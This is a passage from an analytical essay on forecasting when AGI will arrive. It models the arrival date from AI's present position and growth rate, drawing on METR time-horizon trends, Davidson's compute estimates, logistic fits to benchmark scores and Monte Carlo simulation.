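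This reply has a problem when the slowest ability scores zero, because the formula then predicts that AGI will never arrive. In 2023 GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, vision, hearing and memory storage, but two years later GPT-5 scored 70% of full marks for reasoning, 60% for hearing and 40% for vision. A zero often means that the test could not detect early progress, or that developers had not yet added a component. GPT-4's zero for memory storage therefore need not mark the start of a long exponential climb, since its zeros for vision and hearing did not.

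Researchers disagree about how long the gap in memory will last. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that developers would find a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* suggests that methods for updating a model's internal weights as it works may be closer than most people assume. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that a simpler approach, in which models keep written notes and search through increasingly long texts, will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

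Whether notes count as memory depends on how the endpoint is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a weakness, and argue that they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and judge what it achieves, not how. An AI that keeps excellent notes might therefore score near zero for memory under the first definition and well above zero under the second. The second approach seems better for modelling AGI's effects on work, since an employer will not mind where an assistant keeps its memories as long as it can use them.

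Any ability that still scores zero needs separate treatment. The modeller can assign it a low but positive position, or estimate directly how long it might take to solve and check whether that is longer than the time needed for all the other abilities.

### The gap in compute

Effective compute avoids the problem of combining abilities because it measures what goes into AI. The position is the effective compute of the largest training run so far divided by the amount that AGI would require. Both numbers are so large that forecasters usually give the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

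The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation. Davidson multiplied the amount of computation by the quality of the algorithms, so one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. His median guess was that AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used about 3×10^24.

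The gap between those figures is 11.5 orders of magnitude, which puts the present position at three parts in a trillion. This is far below the AGI Score of 27% for a model of the same year, but effective compute grows far faster than test scores do. If effective compute rose by half an order of magnitude a year, a round figure from Davidson's report, the gap would close in 23 years, in 2046. His full simulation, in which AI speeds up research, had a median of 2043.

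Davidson also connected this scale to the share of tasks that AI can perform. His best guess was that AI able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would take 10^32 operations, only 0.01% of his estimate for AGI. He thought that going from 20% to 100% might take anywhere from one to eight more orders of magnitude of compute, but his evidence was indirect. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, would be enough. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and IQ in people suggested about two orders.

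Davidson had evidence for both a ceiling and a floor on AI's position in 2023. He judged that a training run 300 times larger than any so far would still not produce AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, which gives a ceiling. He also concluded that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive work, because automating 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year and estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. The market figure works better as a floor, because tasks that AI could do but that businesses have not yet handed over bring in no revenue.

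Davidson's simulation gave a 10% chance that AI could automate a fifth of software and hardware research by late 2026, with a median date of late 2036. METR's starting guess for automation in January 2026 was 25% to 50% of AI research tasks. The two lists of tasks differ, but if METR's guess is even roughly right, AI passed the one-fifth milestone about ten years before Davidson's median date.

Faster growth in compute can hardly explain that. Effective compute would have needed to grow by 2.5 orders of magnitude a year to get from 3×10^24 to 10^32 in three years, compared with the 0.7 forecast at first in Open Philanthropy's report. Davidson assumed that research would be somewhat easier to automate than other work, but this accounts for only part of the difference. More likely, he set the requirement too high. A modeller in 2026 who kept 10^36 as the endpoint would place current AI much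 too far from it.

The right replacement is unclear. METR's range for going from half of AI research tasks to 99% is three to more than eight orders of magnitude. That distance is shorter than 11.5, but the range is still very wide.

### Spreading belief between the bounds

The two modellers in the earlier example accepted the invented bounds of 1% and 30% but disagreed about what lies between them. One gave every percentage point equal weight, which produces an even spread with a midpoint of 15.5%. The other gave every doubling equal weight, which produces a logarithmic spread with a midpoint of 5.5%, the square root of 0.01 × 0.30. Each modeller sees a 50% chance that the present position is below their midpoint. At 50% growth a year, the first midpoint is 4.6 years from full AGI and the second is 7.2, a difference of more than two and a half years even though the modellers agree about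 the evidence and the growth rate.

They also react differently to new evidence:

| Floor and ceiling | Midpoint, even spread | Years left | Midpoint, logarithmic spread | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 30% | 15.5% | 4.6 | 5.5% | 7.2 |
| 0.1% and 30% | 15.05% | 4.7 | 1.7% | 10.0 |
| 1% and 60% | 30.5% | 2.9 | 7.7% | 6.3 |

If probability is spread evenly between the bounds on the present position, the forecast date depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling brings the date forward by 1.7 years, while lowering the floor tenfold moves it by about a month. If the spread is logarithmic, lowering the floor tenfold delays the date by almost three years. Each modeller should put most effort into the bound that most affects their own result.

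In the formula, the arrival time depends on the logarithm of the present position, so at a fixed growth rate a logarithmic spread of positions makes every date in the range equally likely. An even spread favours early dates, which is probably not what most people intend when they choose it because it seems neutral. At 50% growth, it makes each year a third less likely than the year before.

Steady exponential growth also takes as long to go from 1% to 2% as from 15% to 30%. Someone with no idea how far the growth has progressed should therefore give each doubling the same weight. This makes the logarithmic spread a better default for a modeller who knows only the bounds. A modeller who knows more should use neither. If most of the evidence points to about 10%, the spread should peak there and fall away on both sides, as Davidson's did around his best guess.

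The floor on the present position can't be zero, because a position can halve forever without reaching zero, and each halving adds another doubling time to the wait. At 10% growth a year, the latest date is 48 years away with a floor of 1% and 145 years away with a floor of one in a million. With a floor of zero, there is no latest date. An even spread from zero to 30% still has a midpoint, because it gives almost no weight to the tiniest positions. A logarithmic spread from zero can't exist, because it would have to divide 100% probability equally among infinitely many doublings.

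People who propose a floor of zero usually mean that present methods may not lead to AGI, however much they improve. That worry is reasonable, but it is separate from the question of how far AI has come. The modeller can give it its own probability, say 15%, and spread the other 85% over positions above a positive floor.

### Hanson's argument against being close

Some people have no evidence they trust for a lower or upper bound on the present position. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that such ignorance is a reason to doubt that AGI is, say, five years away.

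Hanson's argument starts from what he calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps. If AGI depended on one giant discovery, someone who expected it in about two centuries should give it a 1 in 200 chance every year, including the next. Hanson thinks innovation seldom works like that. Citations are spread across papers in much the same way in every academic field, and the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. The best locomotives improved mostly through small gains from about 1800 onwards. If AI progresses in the same way, and decades of work have brought it only halfway, the other half is very unlikely to take as little as five years.

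A rough calculation shows how strong the argument is. AI research is about 70 years old. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the period between the start of that research and the arrival of AGI. AGI is less than five years away only if the present falls in the last 5/75 of that period, and the chance of that is about 7%. The final years are a small part of any long period, so someone who knows nothing else should not expect to be in them.

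But this argument is about time, and it fails if "halfway" refers to position. At 50% growth a year, AI that is 50% of the way to AGI will get there in 1.7 years, however many decades the first half took. Hanson's reasoning therefore does not support doubting a position of 50%, though it does support doubting that AI has got that far.

It also weakens quickly as evidence comes in. With bounds of 1% and 30% and growth of 50% a year, AGI is less than five years away if the position is above 13%. The chance of that is 24% if probability is spread evenly between the bounds on a logarithmic scale, and 58% if it is spread evenly on a linear scale. Even the lower figure is more than three times 7%, because the floor of 1% rules out any wait of more than 11.4 years. This result comes almost entirely from a modest claim about the floor and a high growth rate.

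Hanson said in 2019 that the best guide to AGI's closeness was the judgement of people with long and broad experience of AI, and that he would be very surprised to find one who thought it was almost there. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has such experience, and Todd reports that he said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Hanson could discount this forecast, since he also told AI Impacts that people are overconfident about dates when they think in the abstract, and that he trusts researchers more on how far their own problems have come. However, the AGI Score for one such problem, reasoning, rose from zero to 70% of full marks in about two years, which is lumpier progress than his argument assumes.

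The argument is still useful against a high ceiling based on a few impressive demonstrations. Hanson recalled that researchers in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. A modeller who sets a ceiling of 80% or 90% should be able to name the abilities that full AGI requires and show that AI already has most of them.

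## Estimating the yearly growth rate

A modeller who has bounds on AI's present position still needs to know how fast that position is growing. The simplest estimate takes two readings on the same scale. If the position was q some years ago and is p today, then

g = ln(p/q) / years

Suppose AI stood at 4% of full AGI two years ago and stands at 9% now. Its position has grown by a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.811, and dividing by two years gives g = 0.405, or growth of 50% a year. At that rate, AI would cover the remaining log distance, ln(1/0.09) = 2.41, in 5.9 years.

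Suppose the modeller decides that full AGI is ten times further away. The two readings become 0.4% and 0.9%. Their ratio is still 2.25, so g is still 0.405, but the log distance rises by ln 10 to 4.71, and the wait nearly doubles to 11.6 years. In general, moving the endpoint k times further away divides both readings by k, which leaves g unchanged and adds ln k to the log distance. Because the same growth history is compatible with any endpoint, a forecaster cannot infer the remaining distance from past growth alone.

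This cancelling also helps, because an error that multiplies every reading by the same factor does not affect g. METR's time horizons depend on how long people take on each task, and METR treats those times as exact even where it had few human attempts or none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

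An error that grows with task difficulty does not cancel out of the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the times for easier ones. METR would then underestimate recent models' horizons, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

Two readings also conceal whatever happened between them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several leading models, and the formula gives a different doubling time for each pair:

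| Pair of models | Months apart | Change in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 21 | 4 minutes to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 hours to 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 4 minutes to 12 hours | 4.7 months |

Growth appears to speed up at every step, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that the latest acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The doubling time since GPT-5 was 8.1 months if the true figure was 5 hours, and 1.3 months if it was 66 hours. Over the full 35 months, the same uncertainty only moves the doubling time between 3.5 and 5.6 months, because the formula divides the error by the number of years. Readings that are further apart give a steadier rate, but that rate averages over a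 longer and perhaps less relevant past.

### Measured growth in time horizon

With more than two readings, a forecaster can fit a line through all of them. A later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), explains how this works for time horizons. The researchers collected 170 tasks, from one-second choices to software projects of up to 30 hours, and used more than 800 timed human attempts to work out how long most of them take. AI models then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

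chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%. A task whose human time equals the model's horizon therefore has a 50% chance of success, which matches the definition of the horizon.

The last step was to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope is g. Across 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

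In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89. These fell partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, not because AI had started improving faster. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also measured how long people took on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and used estimates for the rest.

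METR changed the tasks again in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

Other tests and conditions give quite different rates. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, on a broader mix of subjects than METR's, and found a doubling time of 373 days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real faults in open-source software, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same year. They suspected that the test's time estimates were too low for the easier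 problems, which would widen the range of task lengths and exaggerate the growth.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Yearly growth factor | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 373 days | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| METR, 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 | 1.22 |
| METR, since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9 | 1.93 |
| METR, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 | 2.31 |
| METR, since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17 | 2.84 |
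| SWE-bench Verified | 70 days | 37 | 3.62 |

The highest g is more than five times the lowest, although every row measures the time horizon of leading AI models.

The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks doesn't explain the recent acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found an unusually easy stretch between 3 and 30 minutes, and a model crossing it would seem to improve quickly. But leading models crossed it between GPT-4 and o1, when the doubling time was 6.3 months, the longest in Lee's series. Growth was faster afterwards, on the harder part of the scale, so correcting for the uneven difficulty might make the acceleration larger.

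### From an index or an input to a position

Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks. Epoch AI's capability index covers a wider range of tasks, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of method behind it. The method estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, so it can compare models that were never given the same test. A model that does well on tests that most others fail gets a high rating, even if it was tested on only a few. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

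Epoch AI has measured growth of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Because the index has an arbitrary zero, a modeller first has to convert its points to a scale with a true zero.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, and 16.4 points a year is one every 111 days. These doubling times closely match METR's 131 days and 3.6 months (about 110 days). The match is weak confirmation because the rule comes from models in METR's sample. If the index and the horizon rose together for those models, converting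 one into the other was bound to reproduce roughly the same trend.

Growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms and more computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers could match a given result a year later with a sixth of the computation. This estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. GPT-3 took about 10^23 in 2020. Training computation therefore grew at most a thousandfold in six years, so its g is at most ln 1,000 / 6, or 1.15, which is a factor of 3.2 a year. This comparison is rough because it mixes two companies and the largest run of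 2026 may have used more. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, which fits these figures, since ln 6 is 1.79, more than 1.15.

Because the two parts multiply, their continuous growth rates add. Effective compute would be growing at 1.79 + 1.15 = 2.94, or nineteenfold a year. A modeller who measures position in effective compute can use that rate directly, but doesn't know how much effective compute AGI requires. On any other scale, 2.94 is the growth rate of an input, and position may respond to it strongly or weakly.

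The simplest conversion assumes that whenever effective compute doubles, the position grows by the same factor. In symbols, position is proportional to C^b, where C is effective compute, and it follows that

g of the position = b × g of effective compute

The exponent b has to come from past data. METR's trend since 2023 has g = 1.93, and dividing that by effective compute's growth rate of 2.94 gives b = 0.66, so each doubling of effective compute has coincided with a horizon about 1.6 times longer. With this exponent, if training computation stopped growing while algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the horizon's growth rate would fall to 0.66 × 1.79 = 1.18, and its doubling time would lengthen from 4.3 months to 7.1. Even 1.18 may be too high, because researchers need computation to find better algorithms.

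An exponent taken from one period can fail in the next when developers find a new way to use their inputs. Pretraining loss is a plausible measure of progress, but it can miss almost all of such a change. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems by rewarding success. A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had a loss of 0.902, according to figures from Kaplan in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the capability index, however, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149. By Naam's rule, that 22-point gain corresponds to more than four doublings of the time horizon.

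In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly found little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A forecaster who used this measure as the scale would have reported almost no growth during one of the fastest periods of progress on record.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

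The score grew by a factor of 16.5 in 13 months. The logarithm of 16.5 is 2.80, and dividing by 1.083 years gives a yearly growth rate of g = 2.59. The log distance from 41.3% to 100% is ln(1/0.413) = 0.884, so a plain exponential reaches 100% in 0.34 years, or about four months, and passes 150% two months later. The score is the share of projects completed, so it cannot exceed 100%, and the curve must start to bend well before it reaches that limit.

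A logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that METR used for the share of research tasks automated, does bend in time. Its formula is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (t − m)))

where m is the date at which the score reaches 50% and s sets the speed. It is easier to use in terms of odds, which grow exponentially at the rate s. A forecaster can therefore keep the two-reading method and simply put odds in place of scores.

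The score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, so the odds rose from 0.0256 to 0.704, a factor of 27.4. The natural logarithm of 27.4 is 3.31, and dividing it by the 1.08 years between the two dates gives s = 3.06 per year. A score of 95% means odds of 19, which is 27 times the present odds. At the same rate, reaching 95% would take ln 27 / 3.06 = 1.08 years, about as long as the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. Reaching 99% would take 19 months.

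| Months after November 2026 | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 98% | 66% |
| 6 | 151% | 76% |
| 12 | 550% | 94% |

The two curves pass through the same two readings and diverge straight away. On a logistic curve, the growth rate of the score is s · (1 − p), so it shrinks as the share of unsolved projects shrinks. It was 2.98 when the score was 2.5% and 1.79 when the score was 41.3%. The exponential fit uses 2.59, the average over the 13 months, which is well above the logistic curve's current rate. An exponential is a reasonable approximation for a score of 2 or 3%, but by 40% it overstates the growth considerably.

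The logistic forecast also makes a weak assumption, that the ceiling is 100%. If 40% of the projects needed some ability that agents could not acquire, the score would level off at 60%, and a curve with that ceiling would fit both readings exactly. METR declined to fit logistic curves to time horizons because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A percentage score at least rules out ceilings above 100%.

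A perfect score on freelance projects would also fall short of AGI on most definitions, since they are only one kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

A second set of scores gives a stranger result, in which agents master longer tasks before shorter ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. If these rates kept growing exponentially after October, they would reach 100% in 7.8 months on the shorter tasks and 7.4 months on the longer ones. On logistic curves, they would reach 95% in 21 months on the shorter tasks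 and 19 months on the longer ones.

Agents should not become reliable at longer tasks before shorter ones, so at least one of the rates is probably misleading. A likely reason, which iXBT attributes to OpenAI, is that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. If people learn which long tasks agents do well and give them those, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve.

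### Choosing a lowest and highest rate

The estimated growth rate depends most on the length of the period used to measure it. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run. METR's later figures of 196, 131 and 89 days also show faster growth for later starting dates. A long period includes years when developers used different methods, while a short one contains few models and lets the forecaster choose a starting date that produces a striking result. METR gave confidence intervals for its trends since 2019 and 2023 but none for the trend since 2024. Unless there is a good reason to think the recent pace will or won't last, the long-run and recent rates both belong in the range.

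Comparisons with an earlier pace also depend on the period and the models chosen. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's range, from 1.3 to 3 times, and its warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

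Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up improves faster than the best AI in the world does, and the model needs the growth rate of the best. (METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, which would make the growth rate itself change over time.)

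When data are scarce, a single release can change the estimated growth rate substantially. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while the next-best models in the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. Had Anthropic released Fable 5.2 a month later, the same logistic calculation would have put 95% about two years away instead of one. A forecaster with only two or three readings should repeat the estimate without the latest one and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

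Changes in how a test is run can have a similar effect. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Sonnet 4.5 came out about 16 and a half months after GPT-4o, so the doubling time between them is 4.4 months on the old software and 3.5 on the new. Some of that difference is noise, and METR judged the software's overall effect to be small. Measuring GPT-4o on the new software and Sonnet 4.5 on the old gives 3.8 months, and the reverse gives 4.0, but both figures mix the change in software with the change in AI.

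Published tests also tend to exaggerate growth because of how people choose them. Kwa and colleagues point out that designers often pick tasks because current models fail them, which leaves plenty of room for scores to rise. Researchers abandon tests that models have mastered and pay little attention to tests on which every model scores zero, so the tests still in use are those on which scores are changing. METR's original tasks are also biased because they all have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, as Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

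Models seem to do worse on work without checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's real work and 9 minutes in Google's, which are respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than the capability index would suggest.

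A constant gap of that size would affect the position but not the growth rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is too short to establish a trend, and Kwa and colleagues found similar growth on the messier half of their tasks, although models did worse on those tasks. Naam's claim is still a good reason to set the lowest growth rate below any measured on a benchmark.

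The lowest growth rate is better set above zero. Even on the slowest measured trend, time horizons double in about a year, and a rate of exactly zero means that AI never advances again, so there is no arrival date to calculate. A lasting ban or a permanent technical barrier is better given a separate probability, like the possibility that present methods never lead to AGI, so that the minimum rate covers only the other cases. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle at Anthropic over the following twelve months, but said that it had little confidence in that conclusion. A useful way to set the minimum is to imagine a specific slowdown, such as the end of growth in training computation, and estimate the rate that would remain.

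The invented range of 10% to 100% a year looks slow beside these measurements. Its upper limit is a doubling every 12 months, almost exactly the slowest rate in the table of time horizons. Anyone who used that range alongside METR's evidence would be assuming that progress towards AGI is much slower than growth in time horizon. With the 131-day doubling time, the position would rise by only 12% at the bottom of the range, or multiply by 2.3 at the top, while the time horizon grew tenfold. A modeller could defend such a large difference if AGI depends mainly on abilities that METR's tasks leave out, but would need evidence about how fast those abilities are improving.

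## Computing the arrival date and finding what moves it

The invented bounds put AI's position between 1% and 30% of full AGI and its growth between 10% and 100% a year. They are an illustration, not a forecast. In the formula T = L / g, they put the log distance L between ln(1/0.30) = 1.204 and ln(1/0.01) = 4.605, and the continuous growth rate g between ln 1.1 = 0.0953 and ln 2 = 0.693. Pairing the extremes gives four arrival times, in years from now:

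| Position | Growth of 100% a year | Growth of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 48.3 |

Slow growth multiplies the wait by 7.3 in both rows, and a less advanced position multiplies it by 3.8 in both columns. In years, moving from the most to the least advanced position adds 4.9 if growth is fast and 35.7 if it is slow, so the effect of uncertainty about position can't be stated in years without assuming a growth rate.

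### Drawing both inputs at random

The corners mark the earliest and latest dates but give no probabilities. To estimate probabilities, modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, calculates the arrival time, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose that L and g each have an even spread between their bounds. For L, this is the same as giving every doubling of the position equal weight. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that a high value of one makes a high value of the other neither more nor less likely. The procedure is then short:

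```
repeat 100,000 times:
    L = random number between 1.204 and 4.605
    g = random number between 0.0953 and 0.693
    T = L / g
    add T to the list

sort the list
median          = value halfway up the list
10th percentile = value one tenth of the way up
90th percentile = value nine tenths of the way up
mean            = sum of the list / 100,000
```

The simulation gives a median wait of 7.4 years and a mean of 9.6. There is an 80% chance that the wait is between 3.4 years (the 10th percentile) and 19.1 years (the 90th). The chance of arrival is 25% within five years and 67% within ten. The midpoint of the earliest and latest corners is 25 years, and there is only a 5% chance that the wait is longer than that.

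Dividing the midpoint of L, 2.905, by the midpoint of g, 0.394, gives 7.37 years, which checks the median by hand. The wait exceeds 7.37 years whenever L is greater than 7.37 × g, and this happens in half of the draws because both spreads are symmetrical about their midpoints.

The same shortcut fails for the mean, because dividing by g makes a drop in g lengthen the wait more than an equal rise shortens it. With L at its middle value, lowering g by 0.2 from its midpoint raises the wait from 7.4 years to 15.0, while raising g by 0.2 reduces it only to 4.9. The slow-growth draws therefore pull the mean up, and about two thirds of all draws give a wait shorter than the mean. The median is the better choice for someone who wants a date with even odds on either side.

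These results depend on the shape of each spread as well as on the bounds:

| Spread of position | Spread of growth | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling equally likely | Even in g | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Every percentage point equally likely | Even in g | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Every doubling equally likely | Every doubling of g equally likely | 10.6 | 13.2 |

The last row has a later median because it gives slow growth more weight. Half of its draws have growth below 29% a year, compared with 48% in the other rows. Two modellers can therefore agree on all four bounds and still publish medians that differ by a factor of two.

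### How far each input moves the date

Doubling the present position reduces the log distance to AGI by ln 2, so AGI arrives ln 2 / g years earlier, which is one doubling time. That is one year at 100% annual growth and 7.3 years at 10%, whatever the starting position.

Doubling g halves the wait, whatever the position. From 1%, there are 6.6 doublings to go, so doubling the position removes one of them and shortens the wait by 15%. From 25%, there are two doublings to go, so doubling the position also halves the wait. Beyond 25%, doubling the position shortens the wait more than doubling g does.

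For small errors, calculus gives

percentage change in T ≈ −(percentage change in a) / L − (percentage change in g)

Overestimating the growth rate g by 10% therefore makes the predicted wait about 10% too short. Overestimating the present position by 10% makes the predicted wait about 2% too short if AI is near 1% of the way to AGI, and about 8% too short if AI is near 30%.

These rules apply to g, not to the yearly percentage r. Going from 50% to 100% growth doubles r but raises g by only 71%. A percentage point of r also matters far more when growth is slow. From a position of 1%, raising growth from 10% to 11% a year brings the arrival date forward by more than four years, while raising it from 99% to 100% brings it forward by less than three weeks. A modeller whose range includes slow growth should therefore estimate the bottom of that range carefully.

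Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy offers a test of the rule for position. His main simulation used a median requirement of 10^36 operations for AGI, and he ran it again with a median of about 10^31. At half an order of magnitude a year, his round figure for growth in effective compute, removing five orders of magnitude should save ten years. The median date moved by 9.6:

| Percentile | Year of full automation, requirement near 10^36 | Requirement near 10^31 | Years saved |
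|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 2.6 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 9.6 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 26.2 |

The close match at the median is partly luck, since growth in Davidson's model is not steady. The other rows are more informative. The shorter distance saved ten times as many years at the 80th percentile as at the 10th, much as the range of positions in the invented example is worth 4.9 years under fast growth and 35.7 under slow growth. (The dates themselves are out of date. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, reports that newer data on compute and algorithms bring the model's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.)

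Uncertainty about the growth rate affects forecasts of AI progress by a given date much more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that under exponential growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that a mean or median may then be of little use to decision-makers. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the total is about 22-fold. After ten years, the faster rate produces 1,024 times as much effective compute growth as the slower one. But the exponential growth rate g rises only from 2.42 to 3.11, so the time needed to reach any fixed amount of effective compute falls by 22%.

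The warning therefore applies strongly to a question such as "how capable will AI be in 2036?" It applies less to an arrival date, as long as growth is certain to be fast. If growth might be very slow, the date also becomes very uncertain.

### Splitting the uncertainty between the inputs

Taking logarithms turns the division in the formula into a subtraction:

ln T = ln L − ln g

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. When two independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances add, so

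Var(ln T) = Var(ln L) + Var(ln g)

For the invented bounds, this is 0.1374 + 0.2723 = 0.4097, so about one third of the uncertainty comes from the present position and two thirds from the growth rate.

This split suggests that the growth rate deserves more research than the present position. If the modeller learned that the position was exactly 5.5%, the middle of its logarithmic spread, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile would narrow only slightly, from 3.4–19.1 years to 4.6–18.7. Learning instead that g was exactly 0.394 would narrow it to 3.9–10.8 years. However, if the modeller learned that growth was only 10% a year, the range would be 16.2–44.7 years, which is wider than the original range in years but narrower as a ratio.

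Growth matters more here only because of the bounds. The highest g is 7.3 times the lowest, and the highest L is only 3.8 times the lowest. Other bounds reverse the ranking:

| Bounds | Highest L ÷ lowest L | Highest g ÷ lowest g | Share of variance from position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1–30%, growth 10–100% a year | 3.8 | 7.3 | 34% |
| Position 1–30%, growth 50–100% a year | 3.8 | 1.7 | 85% |
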